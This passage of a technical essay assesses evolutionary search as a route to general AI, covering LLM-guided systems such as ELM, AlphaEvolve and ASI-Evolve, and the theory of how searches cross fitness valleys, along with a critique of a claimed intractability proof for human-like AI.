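None of this is a success for evolutionary search. DiscoRL trains a population of agents, but it does not produce new agents by copying and varying the best ones. It uses the population to compute a gradient for adjusting every weight at once, whereas selection uses only information about which candidates did better. This also weakens the argument that outer algorithms learn too little from each run, at least where gradients are available.

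More recently, evolutionary search with DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose the changes, has found learning algorithms for games with hidden information that beat earlier ones, according to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*. It is still unclear which kind of search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the methods.

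### When an AI does the designing

People designed the training methods behind the leading models of 2026, and gradient descent sets the models' weights. If the genome corresponds to code, this supports Byrnes, because people wrote the code. But the trained models can now do long, difficult tasks with fixed weights. If one of them turned out to be a general AI, the case he considered his weakest would have come true, and gradient descent would arguably have done most of the design. Either way, evolutionary search would have contributed little.

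The AI companies also report that their models do a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, added that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

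These are companies' claims about their own products, and a small independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents can do competent engineering without producing good research.

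An AI that designs learning algorithms differs from what either side described in 2021. It can read earlier work, form a hypothesis and run a small test, which is the engineering approach Byrnes expected people to take. It can write ordinary code, so it can avoid the speed penalty, and it starts with much of what the field already knows, so it needs less information from each experiment. Byrnes's reasons for preferring informed design to blind search could all be sound even if he is wrong that people will do the designing.

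The success of such a system would not show that evolutionary search works either, since the system proposes changes for reasons instead of at random. The distinction is not sharp, though, because an AI researcher that tries a hundred ideas and keeps the best is also varying and selecting. The important difference for local optima is that it can change several parts of a design together because it expects them to work in combination, so it may cross a fitness valley that single random changes would almost never cross.

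## The case for evolutionary search guided by language models

In an evolutionary search, a language model can propose the mutations, including changes to several parts of a design at once, while scoring and selection stay the same. Supporters of this approach think evolutionary search on computers has been slow mainly because mutations are random. Most random changes to a complicated program break it, so the search spends nearly all its time discarding failures. A language model has learned from programs that people wrote and revised, so it should suggest useful changes far more often.

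### Replacing random mutation

ELM, which Stanley co-invented, was an early version of this approach. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves computer programs. A slight change to code often changes what it does completely, whereas adjusting a neural network's connection strengths slightly usually has only a slight effect on its behaviour. Researchers usually coped by hand-picking a restricted set of operations, as in AutoML-Zero, which limited what could evolve.

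ELM instead used a model trained on code edits from GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. Programmers attach a short message to each edit to explain it, and the model learned to predict the edit from the original file and the message. To mutate a program, ELM gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model wrote the edit.

Lehman and colleagues compared mutation by a language model with random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing a number in the last step, and measured how often a single mutation fixed every bug. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could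 fix all five in one edit, even though it had only 300 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Its success rate changed little as more variables were misnamed, but fell when the fifth, different kind of bug was added.

If the function fails its tests until every bug is fixed, repairing it is the same problem as the bit string that needs three flips at once, and the language model's edits remove the local optimum. Other local optima remain wherever the model cannot produce a better edit. The test also suits the language model very well, because programmers often misname variables and correct them, so GitHub contains many examples. It is weaker evidence of how well the model can make changes that nobody has made before.

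A second experiment used a less familiar task called Sodarace, in which a program describes a two-dimensional robot made of weights and springs, and a simulator measures how far the robot travels. Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity method. It divided robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 categories and saved the best robot in each. At each step it picked a saved robot at random, edited its program, and saved the new robot if its category was empty or if it traveled farther than the robot already there.

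Each run began with one simple handwritten program and tested about a million edits. Nearly all the starting programs led to robots in most of the categories. One based on a square was slower, because it could not produce heavy robots until the search had introduced loops or functions that build on each other. Further training the model on edits kept from earlier runs greatly improved the results.

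A language model can also recombine programs. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a method that puts several parent programs in a model's input and treats what the model writes next as their offspring. In Sodarace, the method generally worked better with more parents, and the model needed no special training on edits.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using a fairly small language model and millions of suggestions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines with only thousands of suggestions. AutoML-Zero's main runs went through trillions of programs. These numbers do not measure efficiency directly, because the tasks were different and a language model's suggestion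 takes far more computation than a random mutation. They do show that a search can work with far fewer candidates when the changes are informed.

AlphaEvolve works in five steps:

1. A person supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with some others for inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
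3. A language model writes an edit, giving the passages to replace and the new code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first, so that bad candidates fail before they use much computing time.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which favours good programs but also keeps different kinds of program available, using ideas from MAP-Elites and from methods that evolve several separate populations.

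The loop then returns to the second step. The original version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to occasionally produce better ones. Because AlphaEvolve needs few candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing time to score each one.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The best-known result concerns multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers for 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48, which works for real and complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but those could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, as Strassen's can.

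Every method of this repeatable kind corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers, T, as a sum of simple pieces:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each u, v and w is a list of numbers, and ⊗ combines three lists into an array by multiplying their entries. The number of pieces, R, equals the number of multiplications, so the goal is to make R as small as possible.

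AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for these lists by gradient descent, and evolved the program rather than the lists. The evaluator ran each candidate program from many random starting points on several matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the smallest R the program reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction matters because R is a whole number that seldom improves, so a search scored on R alone would be on a plateau most of the time. The fraction can rise gradually, which lets selection favor better programs before R falls.

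The winning program came from 15 mutations. These added random noise to help the program explore, changed how it chose its starting values, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the numbers before checking them, so the final method is exact. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. Researchers helped by asking in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers and, for some sizes, by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

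Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that faster matrix code it found cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not seem to depend on Google's own software.

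To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without evolution, the language model received the original program every time instead of programs the search had found. This made the results clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, as did leaving the background information out of the prompt. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when they used only a small language model, let only one function evolve, or stopped the system from improving its own prompts. They published these comparisons as graphs, averaged over three runs, without exact figures.

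The comparisons on these two problems support both parts of the position, that better language models improve the search and that the search finds solutions the same model does not find when it repeatedly starts from scratch. But none of the comparisons included random mutation in the same system, so they do not measure how much of the improvement over older methods comes from replacing random mutation with a language model.

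### Searching for better AI

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI itself, searching over network architectures, training data and learning algorithms, three of the main things that AI researchers work on. Testing a candidate takes much more computation here, since it can require training a model for tens or hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

Xu and colleagues added two parts to the usual loop to make each test more useful. One is a library of notes on existing research, called the cognition base, from which the system retrieves relevant items before a language model writes the next candidate. They say the library is meant to bring human knowledge into the search, so that it doesn't waste expensive experiments on known mistakes. The other part is an analyser, which reads the full results of each experiment and writes a short report for later rounds.

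The architecture search looked for faster versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. It started from about 150 notes from 100 papers and a human design called DeltaNet. Over 1,773 rounds, it tried candidates in very small models, then retested the promising ones in larger models, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at a still larger scale. The data search produced rules for cleaning up Nemotron-CC, a large collection of text. The third search modified GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, and tested the new versions on mathematics.

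| Search | Test | Starting point | Best human-made rival tested | Best result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Average of 14 accuracy tests | 51.04 (DeltaNet) | 51.38 (Mamba2) | 52.01 |
| Training data | Average of 18 tests | 40.17 (Nemotron-CC) | 42.42 (DCLM) | 44.13 |
| Learning algorithms | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 45.92 (GRPO) | None besides GRPO | 50.96 |

The gains are real but modest, especially over the best human-made alternatives. The architecture gain is 0.97 points over DeltaNet but only 0.63 over Mamba2, and chance variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller gain. Cleaner data raised scores by 3.96 points over the original text and 1.71 over the best alternative. Some new learning algorithms brought larger gains, including a rise from 67.5 to 80.0 on one mathematics test. But of the ten algorithms that beat GRPO in a small model,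 only three gave statistically significant improvements across all subjects in a larger one. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the gains may not carry over to models of that size.

Xu and colleagues also traced the origins of the 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet. They found that 44.8% derived from the system's own earlier experiments, 6.6% were new ideas, and the rest, just under half, came from the library of human research. New ideas made up 10.1% of all candidates, so they succeeded less often than ideas with a known source.

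Xu and colleagues tested how much the library matters on an easier problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. Without the library, the search stayed at low scores for longer, then jumped and kept improving. With it, selecting mainly for high scores reached a record-level result in 17 rounds, while MAP-Elites, which keeps different kinds of solution, needed 79. They think diversity matters less when prior knowledge already points the search in a good direction. That may be true, but generalising from a problem that several other systems had already solved would be risky.

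### Open-endedness and the observer

AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve both work towards scores that somebody chose. Some supporters of this kind of search are more ambitious and want to use language models to make open-ended search work. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that this is now achievable and that any AI far beyond human ability will have to be open-ended.

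They define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be designs, programs or ideas. The observer studies the first t of them and predicts what artifact number T will be like. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong that prediction is, and E denotes its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
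- **Learnability:** ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition, novelty, means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than those before it. The second, learnability, means that seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. Suppose an engineering student has studied ten aircraft from a system that keeps designing new ones. The system is showing novelty if the fiftieth aircraft would surprise her more than the eleventh, and it is also learnable if studying forty would have prepared her better for the fiftieth.

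A television showing random static fails the first condition because an observer soon learns what static is like, and later static is no harder to predict, while one that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from the aircraft, and an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time, which is more practical because no finite experiment could show that something stays novel forever.

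They argue that because a superhuman AI would, by definition, do many things better than any human, it must be able to keep making discoveries that are new to people but that people can still learn from. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot do this indefinitely, because an observer who had fully learned the patterns in that text would eventually stop being surprised. Earlier open-ended systems were narrow. AlphaGo, for example, kept finding new ways to play Go, but the rules of the game kept its search manageable. In a wider field, an open-ended search can easily fill up with new things that nobody cares about.

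Hughes and colleagues think language models and similar systems can solve this problem because they have learned human ideas about what is interesting. They can produce meaningful variations on an existing artifact and help decide which ones to keep, so they can supply both mutation and selection. This offers an answer to Clune's open question of what should replace survival as the filter in an artificial system. A system called OMNI had already used a language model to choose interesting training tasks.

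The argument gives a good reason to combine language models with open-ended search, but it does not show that evolutionary search is needed. Hughes and colleagues describe four routes: evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation. They wrote that evolving code beyond specific domains was still an open problem. Their claim is also about superhuman AI, but a system about as capable as an ordinary person would count as general AI, and it might not have to make endless discoveries.

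### The need for an automatic score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it depends on an automatic evaluator. A computer can count multiplications or time code quickly and exactly, but nobody has a comparable test of general intelligence. Existing benchmarks measure parts of it, and a search that tries thousands of candidates against a fixed set of tests may find systems that are good at those tests but not at much else.

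Writing an evaluator can be difficult even for narrow problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers used it to speed up encryption code on Google's chips, but a programmer still had to supply the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. So the search automates inventing solutions, but people still have to work out exactly what they want, which could be the harder part for general AI.

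Defenders reply that a language model can do some of the judging. AlphaEvolve can already use one to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues had not optimised it for this, but they suggest letting language models judge broad ideas first and then testing the survivors by running code. ASI-Evolve's data search provides some support. Its analyser scored cleaned documents out of ten, and models trained on the resulting text did better on average in ordinary tests. But a language model can easily recognise clean text. Judging whether an unfamiliar design is a step towards an intelligence greater than the model's own would be much harder, and the search could end up favouring designs that exploit the model's mistakes.

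ASI-Evolve also suggests that researchers may not need a score for general intelligence if they can improve architectures, data and learning algorithms separately, each with its own score. I find this the more convincing reply, because the searches have already made such improvements on a small scale.

The weakness of this approach is that better components may only produce better versions of today's models. These would lead to general AI only if models of this kind can achieve it.

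### Improving a model that already exists

The other main objection is that ordinary training supplies most of the competence before these searches begin. Even if one of them eventually led to general AI, the search would have improved or finished it rather than originated it.

Lehman and colleagues reply that evolutionary search and a language model can together reach solutions that neither could reach alone. Their model's training data contained no Sodarace programs, yet the search used the model to produce hundreds of thousands of working ones, which became training data for a new model. Novikov and colleagues similarly propose training future language models on what AlphaEvolve discovers. Each search would then contribute to the next model's abilities, and evolution would gradually account for more of the starting point. AlphaEvolve has cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a first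 step towards such a cycle, but Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said each round of feedback took months. Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolve the code of the AI agent that proposes the changes.

Hughes and colleagues add that human discoverers also rely on inherited knowledge. This is a fair reply to the objection that a search must start from nothing to count as creative. It does less to show that evolution could have produced the inherited knowledge, which the argument from natural evolution depends on.

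Human knowledge is also difficult to remove from these experiments. When Xu and colleagues took away the library of research notes, the search still made progress, but the language model writing the programs had learned from human text. That knowledge may also limit the search. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that a language model on its own is of little help with programs very unlike its training data, whereas random mutation can in principle reach any program. If general AI requires an idea unlike anything people have written, a language model's suggestions could steer the search away from it.

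Which part of the process produced the results matters for judging evolutionary search as a method, though it makes little difference to someone who only wants general AI to exist. The fairest test is to compare the search with the same language model working without it. AlphaEvolve did better with the search than the same model did without it on matrix multiplication and sphere packing, two problems where a computer can check every answer.

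## How long a search stays stuck, in theory

Without a language model to suggest several changes at once, an evolutionary search can escape a local optimum only through random variation. Theorists can calculate the average time this takes on simple fitness landscapes. It ranges from seconds to millions of years, depending mainly on how many changes have to happen together.

### Waiting for the right flips

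Suppose the one-candidate loop has reached a local optimum, a string of n bits, and the only better string differs from it in k particular bits. At the usual mutation rate of 1/n, a copy flips all k of those bits with probability (1/n)ᵏ and leaves the other n − k alone with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The chance of success per copy is therefore:

P = (1/n)ᵏ × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each copy is an independent attempt, so the average number of copies needed is 1/P. For 100 bits and k = 3, that is 2.65 million copies, as in the earlier valley example. For k = 10 it is 2.5 × 10²⁰, because each extra bit multiplies the wait by n − 1, or 99. At a million copies a second, crossing the valley would take under three seconds for k = 3 and about eight million years for k = 10.

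The formula does not include the depth of the valley, because a slightly worse intermediate helps the loop no more than a much worse one.

A higher mutation rate shortens the wait. If the loop flips each bit with probability p, a copy crosses the valley with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when p = k/n. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) analysed this choice on such valleys, which theorists call jump functions. For the ten-bit valley, this rate reduces the wait to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ copies, or about four years at a million a second. It also slows the ordinary climb, since fewer copies change exactly one bit, but this hardly affects the total time because single-bit improvements are much easier to find than the ten-bit jump.

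However, nobody knows k in advance on a real problem, and Doerr and colleagues proved that missing the best rate by a small constant factor lengthens the wait by a factor that grows exponentially with k. They proposed choosing the rate at random for every copy. The program picks a number α between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to α⁻ᵝ for some constant β above 1, and flips each bit with probability α/n. They call this heavy-tailed mutation because large values of α remain reasonably likely. With 100 bits and β = 1.5, about 43% of copies use the ordinary rate and about 1.4% use ten times that rate.

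The formulas give these average waits, in copies, for a 100-bit string:

| Bits flipped per copy, on average | Three-bit valley | Ten-bit valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 710,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 27 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Heavy-tailed, β = 1.5 | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Heavy-tailed mutation is within a factor of ten of the fastest option for each valley, though it is the fastest for neither. In experiments with an eight-bit valley, Doerr and colleagues found that it was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150 bits. It also improves the guarantee for the hardest possible landscape with a single best string. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, the guarantee falls from 10²⁰⁰ copies to about 10³³, which is still worse than the roughly 10³⁰ needed when guessing strings at random.

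No choice of mutation rate can do much better on the ten-bit valley. An operator that treats all bits alike has to guess which ten of the hundred to flip, and there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possibilities, so a program that flipped exactly ten bits every time would still need about 200 days at a million copies a second. Real problems may be easier, because in a jump function only one string is better than the local optimum. If a thousand better strings lay ten flips away, the wait would be about a thousand times shorter. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines heavy-tailed mutation with a method that flips more bits the longer it goes without improvement, and the combination can beat either method alone when several better solutions lie at the same distance.

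Doerr and colleagues acknowledge an older objection to very large mutations. Some researchers studying problems with continuous variables concluded that large random changes help only if they happen in the few dimensions that contain the good solutions. In a space with many dimensions, a long random jump almost always lands somewhere useless.

### Recombining candidates and keeping worse ones

Crossover (recombination) can use information that mutation does not have. Suppose two strings each have ten zeros, all in different places, and ones everywhere else. Uniform crossover copies each bit of the child from one parent or the other at random. At each of the 20 places where the parents differ, the child has an even chance of receiving a one, so it is all ones with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For k zeros in each parent, the chance is 1/4ᵏ.

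Such a pair of parents is hard to get, because selection tends to fill a population with copies of the same few successful strings, and crossing two identical strings changes nothing. Doerr and colleagues describe a proof that a program with crossover can cross the valley in about 4ᵏ copies, multiplied by some power of n, if k is small compared with n. But the proof applies only if the program uses crossover very rarely, at most about once in every kn copies. A later proof covers more typical settings and gives a speed-up of about n/log n over comparable programs that only mutate. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, this is a factor of about 22, far less than the roughly 10¹⁴ that the ideal pair of parents seemed to make possible.

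A program can also use non-elitist selection, which sometimes keeps a worse candidate and loses the best one. In principle, this lets the search cross the valley in several small steps instead of one jump. Doerr and colleagues cite an upper limit on the time that a broad class of these programs needs, but it grows like nᵏ, as the ordinary loop's time does. Because this is only an upper limit, the programs could still be faster. At the time, Doerr and colleagues knew of no other analysis for programs that rely on mutation.

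### How populations cross valleys

In nature, carriers of a slightly harmful mutation may leave descendants for some time before the mutation disappears, and one of those descendants may acquire a second mutation that makes the combination beneficial. The population can then cross the valley without the intermediate form becoming common. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) modelled this process in cancer development and called it stochastic tunnelling.

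*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long a population stays stuck. In the simplest case, N individuals reproduce asexually. The first mutation arises at rate μ₀ per individual per generation and lowers fitness by δ, which may be zero. Carriers of the first mutation acquire the second at rate μ₁, and the two together raise fitness by s. Even then, a double mutant's lineage usually dies out by chance, surviving with a probability of about s.

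If the first mutation is neutral, most of the families it starts die out within a few generations. About one in T lasts for T generations, and by then it has about T members and has given the second mutation about T² chances to appear. Success takes about 1/(μ₁s) chances, so a family has to last about 1/√(μ₁s) generations, which happens with probability √(μ₁s). New families start Nμ₀ times per generation, so the expected wait in generations is:

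τ ≈ 1 / (Nμ₀√(μ₁s))

A harmful first mutation almost never lets a family grow beyond about 1/δ members. The family's chance of success falls to μ₁s/δ, and the wait becomes:

τ ≈ δ / (Nμ₀μ₁s)

The neutral formula applies when δ is well below 2√(μ₁s), and the harmful formula applies when δ is well above it. So a slightly harmful mutation can behave as if it were neutral. Both formulas assume that Nμ₀ is well below 1 and that the population is large enough for a family to succeed while it is still rare.

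In a population of 100,000, with μ₀ of one in a million, μ₁ of four in 100,000 and an advantage s of 10%, the wait is about 5,000 generations if the intermediate is neutral. A successful family then needs only about 500 members, or 0.5% of the population. If the intermediate costs 2% in fitness, the wait is about 50,000 generations. If an individual had to acquire both mutations in the same generation, the wait would be about 2.5 million generations. Weissman and colleagues simulated 500 populations for each combination of values they tested, and the results closely matched their theory except at the transitions between different kinds of behaviour.

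Wider valleys make the difference in waiting time between neutral and harmful intermediates much larger. If the combination needs a third mutation that arises at the same rate as the second, the wait with neutral intermediates rises only sevenfold, to about 35,000 generations. If fitness is 2% lower at both intermediate stages, the wait rises 500-fold, to about 25 million generations.

The depth of the valley therefore affects a population but not the one-candidate loop. Evolutionary programs could benefit from tunnelling if they let slightly worse candidates reproduce for a while. Tunnelling would not help much in the earlier toy valley, because strings that score close to zero would leave hardly any descendants.

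Sexual reproduction can combine mutations from different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little recombination can speed up crossing by up to several orders of magnitude, but that recombination slows crossing when its rate exceeds roughly the advantage s. In a large population with frequent recombination and substantially harmful intermediates, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so the population effectively never crosses. Adding individuals to an evolutionary search and mixing them thoroughly could therefore slow it down.

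### Why valleys may be less common than they look

Fitness landscapes are usually drawn with two horizontal dimensions, but a 100-bit string has 100 neighbours, and it is a local optimum only if none of them scores higher. Even if neighbouring strings had completely unrelated scores, only one string in 101 would be a local optimum.

Although only one in 101 of all 100-bit strings is a local optimum, that is still more than 10²⁸ local optima, and a search that only climbs will soon reach one. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* discusses mathematical results for smoother random landscapes, which have many local maxima and many more saddle points, which are peaks in some directions but have a way up in others. It infers that a population will probably end at a local maximum and not the global one. Having many dimensions makes any particular point less likely to be a local optimum, but it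 does not prevent a search from eventually reaching one.

Extra dimensions can also provide a way around a valley. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives an example in which mutations A and B are each harmful alone but beneficial together. If the population first acquires a third mutation, C, it can add A and B with fitness rising at every step, and then lose C. An experiment on A and B alone would show a valley with no way around it. When Kaznatcheev was writing, biologists had measured only very small landscapes. Half of the 12 studies in a survey he cites covered only four or five positions in the genome, so some of the valleys they found might have had detours through untested positions.

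A population can also escape by drifting through a neutral network, much as it drifts across a plateau. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* defines neutral networks as connected sets of genotypes with the same fitness. For a 100-bit string, one neutral step puts 99 new strings one mutation away, and any of them might be an improvement. How much neutral networks help depends on how large they are and how many better variants lie next to them, and biologists know little about either for natural landscapes as a whole.

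The way a search represents its candidates can also remove a valley. The searches in the earlier examples evolved the bit string directly, but a search could instead evolve a small program that prints the string. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (Meyerson, Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes two parent programs that both print only zeros. They differ only in two switches, a and b, which must both be on for a program to print all ones. Each parent has a different switch on. With uniform crossover, a child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting both "on" settings and therefore printing all ones, however long the string is.

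Meyerson and colleagues call this a miracle jump. If the program evolved the strings directly, crossing two strings of zeros could only produce zeros, and mutation would take about 10²⁰⁰ attempts to flip all 100 bits at once. They also proved, more generally, that with programs or neural networks as the encoding, some pair of parents can produce any chosen pattern of offspring by simple crossover, to any desired accuracy. They call such encodings expressive and report that these converge far faster than direct ones on a range of test problems.

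The theorem shows that suitable parents exist, but a search still has to find them. In the miracle jump, both parents already contain instructions for printing all ones, and selection would not favour those instructions until a program used them. They would have to arise by drift or be left over from an earlier task. Expressive encodings therefore suit a search that has already accumulated useful parts better than one that starts from nothing.

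### Climbs too long to finish

A search may also go for a long time without reaching a local optimum. Kaznatcheev used computational complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to challenge biologists' common assumption that a population quickly reaches the nearest local optimum and stays there.

He studied the NK model, in which each of n genes contributes to fitness by an amount that depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. With K = 0, the landscape has one peak, and any population that keeps climbing reaches it in at most n steps. He proved that with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. As on the long paths described earlier, a search that changes one gene at a time and never accepts lower fitness has no shorter route.

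A second result covers processes that can take larger steps. Finding a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for a local optimum where each candidate is quick to check. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in this class have no method whose running time stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in feasible time on every such landscape. That limit applies to processes with large populations, sexual reproduction or neutral drift, and to any that nobody has thought of yet.

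Even a landscape with a single peak can take a long time to climb. Kaznatcheev describes one where every point has an uphill path to the top of fewer than n steps. But a population that takes a random improvement at each step needs a number of steps that grows roughly like e to the power of the cube root of n, which for large n exceeds any fixed power of n. The local scores don't distinguish the short path from the others.

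Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, compares an ordinary mountain with a maze. A population in the maze can keep adapting indefinitely without the environment changing, so the difficulty that keeps evolution from reaching a peak also allows it to be open-ended.

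A search that is still improving can look stuck in a local optimum, because improvements usually get smaller as a population adapts. If each one were half the size of the last, the twentieth after the first would be only about a millionth as large, and an observer could easily conclude that progress had stopped. A computer search can check by testing every single-step change to its best candidate, if there are few enough of them. Biologists can rarely do this. Kaznatcheev gives the example of immune cells, whose antibodies adapt within days and typically stop after six to eight changes to the cells' DNA. Nobody had tested all the possible single changes, so the cells may not have reached a local optimum, even though they appear to have reached one quickly.

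Kaznatcheev's results concern the worst landscapes the model can produce. He chose the worst case because biologists had no good evidence about which landscapes are typical, and he did not show that natural ones are this hard. His results refute the assumption that a population must reach a peak quickly, but they do not establish how often it fails to.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

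*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) applies complexity theory more ambitiously, to AI itself. It claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". If the proof were sound, it would apply to many of the methods people hope will produce general AI, and escaping local optima would be a minor concern.

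The proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as they like of situations and the ways people behave in them. Let s be a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that count as human-like in s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing, and the engineer's method does not have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if this easier version of the problem is impossible in practice, building human-like AI in the real world must be at least as hard.

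They prove that the generous version is hard by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in this problem consists of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. It is guaranteed that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which. Complexity theorists have shown that this is intractable. If the engineer had a method that could learn from any examples, they could run it on these and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the method cannot exist.

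Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument begins with examples of human behaviour, but that solving Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that works on examples from any source a reasonably fast program could imitate. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary strings of bits. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

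To show that something must be wrong with the proof, he replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that even learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level is intractable.

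To repair the argument, a defender would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters for human-like intelligence. They could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain examples that nobody could learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out such algorithms in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, their notes may make the examples easier to learn from. Leaving the notes out of the data, or hiding the secret key to a code, would only show that learning is impossible without the necessary information.

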